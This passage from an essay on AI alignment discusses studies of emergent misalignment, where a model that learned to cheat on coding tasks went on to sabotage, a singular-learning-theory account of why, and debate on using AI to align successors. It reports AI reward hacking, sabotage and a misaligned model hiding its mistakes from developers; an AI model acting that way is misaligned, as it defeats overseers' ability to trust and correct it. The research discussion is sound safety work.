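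This explanation has had a practical use. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. One would expect this if a model learns from the character its actions imply, and the result resembles the control with the security class.

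So the experiment led to more than a curiosity, which counts against general pessimism about work on current models. It also partially answers Johnson's request for examples. Researchers first found the effect in a large commercial model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, June 2025) then showed it in a model with only half a billion parameters, trained on bad medical advice, among other things. Once researchers knew what to look for, they no longer needed a large model. Johnson could fairly reply that "character" is a borrowed everyday word. Nobody can yet calculate how misaligned a model will become from its training data, the way an engineer can calculate Carnot's limit from two temperatures.

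Some mathematicians and AI researchers want a theory that would make such calculations possible. In *You Are What You Eat* (February 2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on other data. Tests alone therefore cannot give strong assurances of safety. They propose to study mathematically how patterns in data produce structure in a network, and how that structure determines the network's behaviour in new situations.

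Their approach draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It assigns each possible solution *a* a score, roughly

*F*a = *n* *L*a + *λ*a log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L*a is the average error and *λ*a measures the solution's complexity. An ideal statistical learner favours the solution with the lowest score. Suppose that "write insecure code" and "be a bad character" fit 6,000 examples equally well, but the second has a *λ* that is 0.5 lower. Other things being equal, the learner favours the bad character by a factor of the square root of 6,000, or about 77.

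These values of *λ* are invented to illustrate how a small difference in complexity could lead a model to learn a broad lesson instead of a narrow one, and why the theory might one day explain the experiment. The formula describes an idealised learner, whereas companies train their models by making many small adjustments, and *λ* is hard to estimate in a large network. Still, this programme involves both theory and experiments on current models, because its mathematics is about trained networks and researchers can test it on them.

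### Whether today's models can help align the next ones

Hubinger values these experiments but still worries about future models, despite the good behaviour of current ones, because developers have not yet met the hardest parts of the problem. People can still check most of what today's models do, but will find this much harder with systems smarter than they are. Training on long tasks in the real world may also reward a model for gaining power. If alignment only required training away behavioural problems that are easy to detect, he would put it near the easy end of Chris Olah's scale, around the steam engine, and would not expect developers to fail.

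*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes even that. When a steam engine fails, it breaks or at worst kills its driver, and the builder tries again. The essay compares a superintelligence to a vehicle that its makers must get right the first time, though they have never heard of brakes or steering. It argues that even if a developer aligned a system not quite powerful enough to kill everyone, a mistake at the final stage could still be fatal. The history of boilers supports this objection, since engineers could learn from explosions only because most people survived them.

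Optimists reply that alignment can proceed in small steps. If today's model is aligned, it can help align a slightly more capable one, which can help with the next, so the gap between overseer and system stays small. This is a serious answer to the worry that people will be unable to check systems smarter than themselves, but it depends on how reliable each step is. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of ten succeeds about 60% of the time. The odds would be better if later models caught earlier mistakes, and worse if a misaligned model hid its mistakes from its successors' developers.

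Carlsmith argues more broadly for using AI labour because learning to build superintelligence safely may take an enormous amount of work, while AI systems may be speeding up the development of more powerful AI. Safety research could then keep pace only if AI systems did much of it too. He hopes to start with empirical research, where results are easier to check, and to use what it teaches about training and oversight to get trustworthy help with conceptual questions. He thinks this could fail in many ways and that developers would still need to hold back capabilities to make time for it, but that they should try extremely hard.

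This plan addresses Johnson's concern better than automating experiments alone would, because it includes the conceptual work she thinks is missing. AI systems might need only an afternoon to get through the kind of confusion that took Darwin a year and a half. But people would still have to recognise a good new concept, and that can be slow. Carnot's book, for example, had few readers until 1834, when the engineer Émile Clapeyron restated its argument in mathematical form.
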